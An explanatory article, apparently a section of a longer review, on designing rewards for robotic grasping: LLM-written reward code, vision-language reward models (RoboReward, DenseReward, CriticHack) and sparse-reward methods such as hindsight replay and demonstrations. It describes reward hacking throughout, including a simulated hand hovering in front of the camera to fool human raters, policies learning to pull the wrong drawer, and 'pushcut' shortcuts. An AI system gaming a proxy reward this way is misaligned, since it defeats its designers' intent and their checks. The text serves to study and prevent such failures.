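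The final reward solves the problem in both cases. For the cube, it is 10 × 1,000 × 6.05, or 60,500, while holding the cube still forever is worth 600 after discounting. Even if a failed lift lost the robot all other reward, a 1% chance of success would make trying worthwhile.

Nearly all the reward now depends on the success test. The test for the cube checks only its height, so a robot that tipped the cube up with a single finger would pass and still earn about 30,500.

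The success test for another task appears to be backwards because the printed code contains an extra "not". A robot holding a vial has to lower it into a centrifuge. Under the user's description, this is solved when the vial is at a height of 8 cm or less and both fingers still touch it. The code instead gives the reward when the vial is low enough and the robot has either lost its grip or moved the vial more than 4 cm sideways. If the researchers ran the code as printed, a robot would receive the final reward for letting go at the bottom but not for doing the task properly. The error may be only a slip in the appendix, but a short success test written by a model still needs the same checking as one written by a person.

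Across the ten tasks, the generated rewards led to high success rates in most cases, while a hand-written reward based only on distance solved a few tasks, and only occasionally. This is a weak baseline, since a staged reward or a few rounds of Eureka's revisions would have been harder to beat. The user's descriptions also helped considerably by giving thresholds in millimetres, and most episodes started with the gripper at the object or already holding it, which removes much of the exploration problem. Two of the weights in the cube-stacking code carry the comment "manual", so a person may have adjusted them.

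### Learning a reward from what people see

Code can only reward what the simulator or the robot's sensors measure, but a person can usually tell from a video whether a robot has grasped something. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short clips of a simulated robot. The model learned to give higher rewards to behaviour like that in the clips people preferred.

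#### The hand between the camera and the object

Krakovna and colleagues describe a grasping task in which the simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp to the people watching.

A single viewpoint makes this possible because everything along a straight line from the lens lands on the same pixel, so the image doesn't record distance. If a ball is 1 m from the camera, a hand 30 cm closer to the camera covers the ball just as a grasping hand would, and looks about 1.4 times as large as it would at the ball. Someone who doesn't know exactly how big the hand should look has little to judge its distance by, particularly in a bare simulated scene. A second camera at the side would show the gap between the hand and the ball.

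Hovering in the right line of sight is also much easier than grasping because it requires no contact or careful closing of the gripper, so a robot exploring at random will probably find it first. Once people have preferred a few clips of hovering, the reward model reinforces that behavior.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest correcting a reward model's errors with further feedback. That works when people can see what the model has misjudged. Here the people were wrong too, so more judgements based on the same camera view would only have reinforced the model's error.

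### Reward models trained on robot video

More recent reward models start from a *vision-language model*, a network trained on large amounts of images and text. The reward model takes a video and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", and returns a score for success or progress. Such a model could reward many tasks, and could do so on a real robot without tracking the object's position.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 of these models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model scored the end of an episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers' own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest *mean absolute error*, the average gap between a model's score and the correct one, at 0.67. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had robotics-specific training, had an error of 0.91.

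Some individual errors were much larger. In one video, the gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER gave it 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked the same model what happened in the video, it described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. They think it had filled in what usually happens next. In another video, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gave 5 out of 5 to a final frame in which the gripper still seemed to be holding the monkey above it. This is similar to the 2017 case, since a toy held above a towel can look like it is on the towel from one camera.

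The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using different sources of reward. The arm received the reward once, at the end of each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward used in training | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

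RoboReward 8B produced a large improvement without a hand-written distance term. But the arm started with a policy trained on demonstrations, so it didn't have to learn to reach the object from the reward alone.

#### Where the failures come from

A reward model has to learn to recognize failure, but most robot recordings show successes. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from successful recordings in two ways. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos short, so that they showed the task only partly done.

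Training with the artificial failures reduced the smaller model's error on the whole benchmark from 1.45 to 0.85. On the part of the benchmark that contains natural failures by real robots, the error hardly changed (0.80 without the artificial failures and 0.81 with them). The improvement therefore came from the other recordings, many of which the researchers had turned into failures by the same methods. Cutting or relabelling a video of a successful grasp doesn't produce footage of a gripper missing the object.

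*DenseReward* instead simulates physical failures. Its software plans a pick-and-place movement in five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place), then disrupts it at a chosen point. Each frame gets a progress label between 0 and 1.

| Outcome | How the software causes it | Progress labels |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Shifts the grasp target so that the gripper closes beside the object | Rise until the attempt, then fall |
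| Collision | Plans the path with collision avoidance switched off | Rise until the impact, then fall |
| Fall | Rotates the gripper at random while it carries the object | Rise until the drop, then fall |
| Jitter | Adds noise to the joints at every step | Lower throughout |
| Recovery | Lets the arm collide, then plans a clear path | Fall at the collision, then rise again |

A spoiled grasp sometimes succeeds, so the software discards any "miss" in which the object moved noticeably. This process produced about 12,500 simulated episodes, and other datasets brought the total to about 26,600.

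The labels still rise as the gripper approaches the object, so a model that learns them perfectly has learned a staged reward whose distance term gives partial credit for getting near. Unlike in most hand-written versions, this credit shrinks after a failed attempt.

On the paper's test data, *DenseReward* had a mean absolute error of 0.081 on this scale from 0 to 1, which rose to 0.131 when the failure episodes were left out of training. General vision-language models had errors of 0.28 to 0.34, and RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.23. This comparison favours *DenseReward* because the test labels follow its own convention for how progress rises and falls, which the other models had never learned. On recordings of real robots, its error was 0.259, while the other models had errors of 0.48 or above. An average error of a quarter of the scale is still enough to confuse a near-miss with a lift.

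The paper's control test was to move a gripper close to an object, which is much easier than grasping it. At each step, the simulator tried 28 possible actions: 27 combinations of moving 5 cm either way or staying still along each axis, plus opening or closing the gripper. The reward model scored a picture of each result, and the robot carried out the action with the highest score. After 15 steps, the researchers recorded the closest the gripper had come to the object. The average was 0.229 with *DenseReward*, presumably in metres, and 0.267 with the best of the other models, though one of the others came closer when the object was a can. The test measured only distance, and a gripper 23 cm away is too far to grasp anything, so the results support only the claim that the model helps a robot approach.

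Tests on a real arm are more relevant here. Adding the model's score to an existing training method raised success at stacking cups from 60% to 80%, and at putting a ball in a basket from 40% to 70%. Each task had ten trials, so the gains were two and three successes. The reward formula is worth copying. It subtracts 1 at every step and adds the model's score, which is at most 1, so the reward for an unfinished step is never above zero. Even if the model wrongly gave a hovering gripper the maximum score, the robot would gain nothing by staying there.

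#### A separate check for the grasp

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, learn the stages of a task from 30 videos of successful attempts. A vision-language model first divides each video into stages. One network then learns to recognise the current stage, and another estimates progress within it. With K stages, numbered from 0, a robot in stage k with progress p receives

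(k + p)/K

per step, and 1 when the simulator detects success. In the last of four stages the robot already earns between 0.75 and 1, so this is safe only if the episode continues after success.

Because the networks were trained only on good attempts, their scores for anything else are unreliable. Yang and colleagues add checks for *out-of-distribution* images, those unlike the training videos. If the recent frames are too unfamiliar, the estimated stage resets to the first. If the current image is moderately unfamiliar, the progress estimate relies on the most similar moments in the expert videos, and if its unfamiliarity exceeds a set limit, the estimate becomes zero. These checks prevent the robot from earning reward in some strange ways, but they presumably also withhold reward from good grasps that none of the videos show.

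These checks may miss an empty gripper because the gripper fills so little of the image that the scene still looks normal overall. Another small network therefore checks the image for a stable grasp, and the stage can't advance from grasping to moving until the network detects one.

The researchers tested the module by removing it in two Meta-World tasks, picking up an object and pushing a coffee cup. Without it, the reward moved on to the next stage before the robot had a secure hold, and robots often carried an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a learned reward repeats the fault of a badly placed closing bonus, but the paper shows it as learning curves over four runs and gives no rates. Neither this test nor the paper's other ablation removes the out-of-distribution checks, so their contribution is unknown.

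The learned reward did better than two older image-based rewards on all 14 simulated tasks. It did about as well as hand-written rewards at pulling a cube (96% for both) and pushing one (94% against 93%). At picking up a cube, the only one of these three tasks that needs a grasp, it reached 63%, while ManiSkill's hand-written reward reached 96%.

### When a policy trains against the model

A test on recorded videos measures how well a reward model scores existing behaviour. During training, the policy produces new behaviour and repeats whatever scores well, so a scoring error that was rare on the recordings can become common.

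*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a robot learning to fit a nut in simulation received its reward only from a general vision-language model. The reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes two ways such training goes wrong. One is reward hacking, where the reward model scores a failed attempt as a success. The other is that the model correctly identifies failure but gives scores too flat or noisy to learn from. General models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly led to the first problem, while the paper's own model, trained for this purpose, more often led to the second. All the models tended to miss brief events and misjudge objects that were partly out of view. They also gave moderate scores for nearness or alignment without completion, so the robot received a proximity reward that nobody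 had written.

#### More successes and more failures of one kind

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model can distort behaviour even while success improves. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before further training, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly pulled the upper one in 14.1%. The researchers then continued training with different rewards and used the simulator's own data to measure the changes in percentage points.

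| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three looked good by success rate alone. The effect also appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials, policies trained with Robometer pulled the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy and 10.0% for policies trained on completion.

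Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, hardly better than chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Its overall accuracy did not reveal this weakness either, because most failures were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula. Their training includes a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy. In the ideal case, the new frequency of each behaviour is proportional to

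old frequency × e^(r/β),

where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The next table applies this to the drawer, using Robometer's average scores and β = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. It treats every attempt as scoring the average for its kind.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
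| Other failures | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

In the experiment, the first two shares ended at about 27% and 25%. Pulling the wrong drawer can become more common even if it scores lower than success, because it only has to score higher than the average attempt, which is poor early in training.

The same arithmetic should apply to near-misses in grasping, although the paper didn't test them. If a gripper hovering beside a cube scores 0.5 and most attempts score 0.2, hovering will at first become more frequent, along with real grasps. Stronger optimisation then favours the attempts with the highest scores. Hovering should fade if those are all real grasps, but it can displace grasping if the model gives a few hovering attempts perfect scores.

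This qualifies a more optimistic result from Lee and colleagues. In simulation, they found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of policies trained with it, and concluded that recordings are a good guide. The two findings are compatible because a better model tends to produce more successes, as RoboReward did on the real arm, but its average error and the success rate don't show which failures are becoming more common at the same time.

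#### Checking the model before training

A reward model spares the designer from writing a formula, but its score for an image is still a proxy, as distance was. Faults that used to lie in the formula's weights now lie in the network's errors, where they are harder to find. Anyone can calculate from a written reward that hovering earns 0.8 per step, but the only way to find out what a reward model gives for hovering is to run it on images of a hovering gripper.

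Luo and colleagues turn this into a routine. They run the initial policy 120 to 512 times, compared with 5,040 attempts for one training run. They label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, which a person can do from video, and have the reward model score them all. If the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they had made it before training.

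In one of those studies, the robot had to stack a bright red cube and leave a similar cube alone. Its initial policy chose a cube by position, so each wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the two had to be compared directly. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. The researchers predicted that training would go wrong only when the wrong cube was in that position. In that arrangement, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, and it eliminated them in the other two arrangements tested.

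They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, re-renders the images and gives them to Robometer. Pulling the wrong drawer then doesn't show in the images, so it earns little reward. With this change, success at the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure.

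The repair works because the error involves an object that the software can put back. A gripper that hovers beside the right cube has moved nothing else, so the new images and the score would be the same as before. For that error, the designer needs other evidence that the cube is in the gripper, such as a view from a second camera, a contact sensor reading or the cube's height.

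## Learning to grasp without proximity rewards

A designer can also leave out the distance term, whether written or learned, and reward only success. The robot then gets no reward for hovering, but an untrained robot almost never succeeds, so it has little reward to learn from. Starting some episodes partway through the task helped the Lego-stacking arm with this problem. Other methods learn more from failed attempts, train simpler skills alongside the task, or start from human demonstrations.

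### Learning from failed attempts

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that treats a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. The policy receives a goal as input, such as a target position for a cube. The reward at each step is −1 if the cube is away from the target and 0 if it is there.

Suppose the target is 20 cm to the right of the cube, and the arm knocks the cube 8 cm to the left. The algorithm stores the attempt twice, once with the original target and once with the target moved to where the cube ended up.

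| Steps | What happens | Reward with the original target | Reward with the new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | The arm reaches the cube | −1 | −1 |
| 25–29 | The cube slides left | −1 | −1 |
| 30–50 | The cube rests 8 cm to the left | −1 | 0 |

The first copy earns no more reward than an attempt in which the arm only moved through the air. The second is a successful example of moving a cube 8 cm to the left. Relabelling is valid because the target affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the cube responds to them. It requires an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different target.

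With hindsight replay, the robot learns little until it touches the cube. If the cube never moves, the new target is where the cube already was, so every action counts as a success. Pushing the cube produces only targets on the table, so the robot learns nothing about lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues couldn't train a pick-and-place policy until they started half the training episodes with the cube already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table and others in the air. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reports that hindsight replay alone always failed at pick-and-place when no episodes started with the cube in the gripper.

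#### The 2017 comparison with shaped rewards

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a simulated arm with a two-finger gripper on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and moving it to a target in the air. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. With the sparse reward, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly when it used hindsight replay and none without it.

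They then replaced the sparse reward with shaped ones based on the distance from the object to its target, some rewarding closeness and others rewarding progress. The arm failed to learn any of the tasks with any of these rewards, with or without hindsight replay. In a footnote, they add that rewarding the gripper for moving towards the object didn't help either, so they did try a proximity reward, but only briefly.

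The paper suggests two reasons. The shaped reward differs from the test of success, which is whether the object ends up within a few centimetres of the target. It also penalises moving the object the wrong way, which can discourage the robot from touching it.

The second reason is easy to check for the shaped reward that performed best, the negative squared distance. Suppose a box is 20 cm from its target, and an arm that can't yet steer it knocks it 5 cm in a random direction. The squared distance starts at 400 cm². It falls to 225 cm² if the box moves straight towards the target and rises to 625 cm² if it moves straight away, but the average over all directions is 425 cm². The arm therefore earns a higher reward on average by leaving the box alone, and the researchers did see policies that had learned not to touch it. Under the sparse reward, a push that misses the target earns the same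 as no push.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from one older learning algorithm and a few generic reward formulas, and in the same year Popov and colleagues trained an arm to stack bricks with a carefully staged reward. The result may also reflect a technical problem. The training procedure limited value estimates to between −50 and 0, the possible range under the sparse reward. If the researchers kept this limit for the shaped rewards, it would have cut off the positive values that a reward for progress produces.

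The trained pick-and-place policy transferred to a physical robot. It succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with position errors of about 1 cm added to its inputs.

Later researchers kept the method but changed other parts of the training. *Towards advanced robotic manipulation* (2022) examined the method's weaknesses in simulation and on a real robot, and proposed alternatives that brought back reward shaping. In *Contact Energy Based Hindsight Experience Prioritization* (2023), Sayar, Bing and colleagues used touch readings and the object's movement to choose which past attempts to learn from, but did not reward the robot for contact.

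### Practising simple skills separately

A staged reward trains a single policy on every stage at once. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) instead gave each reward its own policy. In simulation, one policy might learn to touch something with the fingers, another to move a block, and another to stack it, the main task. Most of these rewards were sparse and came from simple sensor readings.

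A *scheduler* decides which policy controls the arm, and in the simulated experiments it chose twice per episode. The simplest version chose at random. A learned version tracked how much main-task reward had followed each choice in the last 50 attempts and favoured the choices that had led to more. Every policy learned from the data collected by all of them. A policy that moves the block leaves the gripper near it, which makes it easier for a lifting policy to find its reward.

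Keeping the rewards separate also removes the main task's incentive to hover. A policy rewarded for proximity may learn to hover perfectly, but its reward never counts toward the lifting policy's return. The policies still share some network layers, so practice at one skill can influence another.

With the random scheduler, the 36 simulated arms learned to stack a block in about 5,000 episodes each, or about 65 million steps in total. Popov and colleagues needed fewer than ten million steps for a similar task with their staged reward. The tasks and algorithms differ, but the gap suggests that avoiding a hand-tuned reward can require much more data. The same simple skills also worked, however, when the researchers replaced the block with a banana-shaped object. They would have expected to retune a shaping reward for that change.

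To teach a real arm to lift a brick, Riedmiller and colleagues added rewards for opening the fingers, closing them, and being near the brick. They used the proximity reward only to train a separate policy. The arm learned to lift after about 1,200 episodes, or ten hours, and then succeeded in all of about 50 trials. The researchers had simplified the controls from nine joint velocities to four numbers, because learning with the full controls would have taken several days of continuous operation.

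### Starting from demonstrations

A person can show the robot how to reach the reward. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues did this with a simulated 24-joint hand in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017). In the ball-moving task, the reward was 10 when the ball was within 10 cm of its target and another 20 within 5 cm, but there was no reward for bringing the hand to the ball.

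The policy first learned to imitate the demonstrations, then improved through reinforcement learning. Imitation alone usually failed. In a hammering task, for example, the hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. But imitation gave the robot sensible movements to vary, which was enough for it to start learning from the sparse reward. During reinforcement learning, a gradually fading term kept the policy close to the demonstrations, so they could still guide the later parts of the task. The hand learned in the equivalent of about five hours of robot time. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning found policies that succeeded but moved erratically.

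In 2025, Hu and colleagues combined a sparse reward with 100 suboptimal demonstrations and 80,000 steps of further practice for a simulated task of picking up a barely visible object. The value estimates used the object's exact position during training, so the method still required that information even without a proximity reward.

#### Vision-language-action models

A more recent starting point is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. Developers train it on large collections of images, text and robot recordings, then on demonstrations of particular tasks. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model further in simulation, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one.

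The model makes a group of attempts from the same starting situation. To score each attempt, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the researchers discarded such groups and collected more attempts.

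They tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of instructions such as putting a bowl on a plate, and on RoboTwin 2.0, a harder benchmark for two-armed robots. The table gives average success rates. The RoboTwin figures cover five tasks.

| Benchmark | Demonstrations per task | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO | 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
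| RoboTwin 2.0 | 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

On LIBERO, one demonstration plus practice beat 50 demonstrations without practice. This saves a lot of human effort, but it relies on a simulator that can run many attempts and judge each one correctly.

On RoboTwin, a model that never succeeded at the start never improved. In the 2026 version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that models gained almost nothing when their initial success rate was below about 5%. On a task of picking up two bottles, a model that began at 1.2% reached only 4.3%, while one that began at 29.7% reached 68.3%. At those starting rates, only about 9% of the first model's groups of eight attempts contain any success, compared with 94% of the second's. Demonstrations therefore replace the proximity reward as the way to get the robot close enough to success for practice to help.

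The researchers also tested models on real arms after training them entirely in simulation. Reinforcement learning raised average success on four tasks from 17.5% to 38.5%. Success at picking up a bottle, which takes precise alignment, rose from 0% to only 14%.

Practice on this scale is hard on real robots. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) used 5,120 simulated episodes per task to improve a vision-language-action model. If each attempt took 20 seconds, a single real arm would need about 28 hours per task, not counting resets.

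A reward of 1 for success also gives the robot no reason to be quick. *PolicyTrim* (2026) points this out and adds a reward for saving steps. The reward in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) subtracts 1 for every step before the end and a large constant for failure. The constant has to be large because a robot that needs 200 steps to succeed would score higher by failing after 20 if the penalty for failure were less than 180.

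Some researchers still use denser rewards for these models. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several recent methods that reward estimated progress through the task.

#### Human corrections on real robots

A person can reduce a real robot's failed attempts by taking over when it starts to fail. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a widely used system of this kind. It stores demonstrations and live corrections alongside the robot's own experience and learns from all of them.

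*ReF-HIL* (2026) tried to make better use of human corrections. For each of five tasks on a real arm, training began with 20 successful demonstrations. The robot then practised on its own, and a person stepped in with a hand-held controller to correct it. The researchers recorded how much help the robot needed during training and tested the final policies without help. Both measurements matter, since a robot can have a high success rate in training only because someone keeps correcting it.

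The main drawback is that someone has to stay with the robot while it practises. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) also criticises such systems for using reinforcement learning for the whole task. For grasping, a conventional controller could often bring the gripper to the object, so the robot would only have to learn the contact.

A person can help a robot learn without controlling it. In the towel and drawer experiments by Lee and colleagues, the person only had to judge each episode after it ended.

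### When the robot pushes instead of grasping

One RoboTwin task is to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After success-only training, the model pushed the can into place instead. It learned the same shortcut in other tasks that required placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut" and present it as a creative discovery.

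They explain that pushing and grasping earn the same reward if the can ends up in the right place. Equal rewards don't explain why the model came to prefer pushing, but a likely reason is that pushing succeeded more often. If every success earns 1, and pushes work 60% of the time and grasps 30%, pushing earns twice as much on average. The model could have first discovered pushing when a botched grasp nudged the can into place.

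The training settings also allowed the change. The researchers increased the randomness of the model's actions and removed a common penalty for moving away from the initial policy. That penalty might have kept the model closer to the demonstrated grasp. The paper illustrates the pushing with image sequences, so it is unclear how often the model pushed or whether it still grasped in some situations.

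Riedmiller and colleagues saw something similar on their real arm in 2018. When the task was to bring a block to a given place, the arm sometimes lifted it and sometimes dragged or pushed it with one finger.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. If the can only has to be next to the pot, pushing is a good solution and avoids the risk of dropping it. Pushing is a fault if the can is open and might tip over, if the table scratches easily, or if the designer was using the task to teach grasping. In those cases the can's position is itself a proxy for what the designer wanted. A reliable pusher earns more success reward than a less reliable grasper, but the designer would prefer the grasper, so the success reward and the designer's intended reward are a hackable pair in the sense that Skalse and colleagues defined.

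Designers can rule out pushing by changing the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues put their pick-and-place targets in the air so that the robot would have to grasp, and locked the fingers in their pushing task to prevent grasping. A designer who needs the can to end up on the table could require the robot to lift it at some point. The success test would then have to track whether the lift happened, since the final scene looks the same either way. A bonus for closing the fingers would also favour grasping, but it could bring back the problems of a badly weighted reward stage.

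### What each method costs

The methods differ mostly in who or what gets the robot to its first success. The data figures in this table are examples from the experiments above, not minimum requirements.

| Method | Data | Human effort | What has to detect success | Room for distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight replay | At least 160,000 simulated episodes in a full training run | Low, once the goals are defined | A test that works for any goal, using stored object positions | Errors or omissions in the goal test |
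| Scheduled simple skills | About 180,000 simulated episodes for stacking, or 1,200 real ones for lifting | Choosing the skills and writing a reward for each | A test for the task and one for each skill | Mainly the task's own test, since a bad choice of skill mostly wastes practice |
| Demonstrations or a pretrained model, then success-only training | 1 to 1,000 demonstrations per task, plus thousands of simulated attempts | Collecting demonstrations | One verdict per attempt | Whatever the verdict ignores, such as pushing |
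| Human corrections | 20 demonstrations per task, plus practice on the real robot | A person present during practice | A verdict that works on the real robot | Errors in the verdict, and habits copied from the person |

All four depend heavily on detecting success correctly. A simulator can check the cube's position, but a real robot has to rely on a person, sensors or a reward model, all of which make errors.

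False successes do the most harm early in training. Suppose a detector counts 5% of failed attempts as successes. If the robot succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts produce one true success and about five false ones, so most of the rewarded attempts are failures. Once the robot succeeds half the time, 100 attempts produce about 50 true successes and only two or three false ones. If the false successes are scattered at random, they mainly slow learning. If they all come from one kind of failure, such as a gripper blocking the camera's view of the cube, the robot may learn to repeat it.
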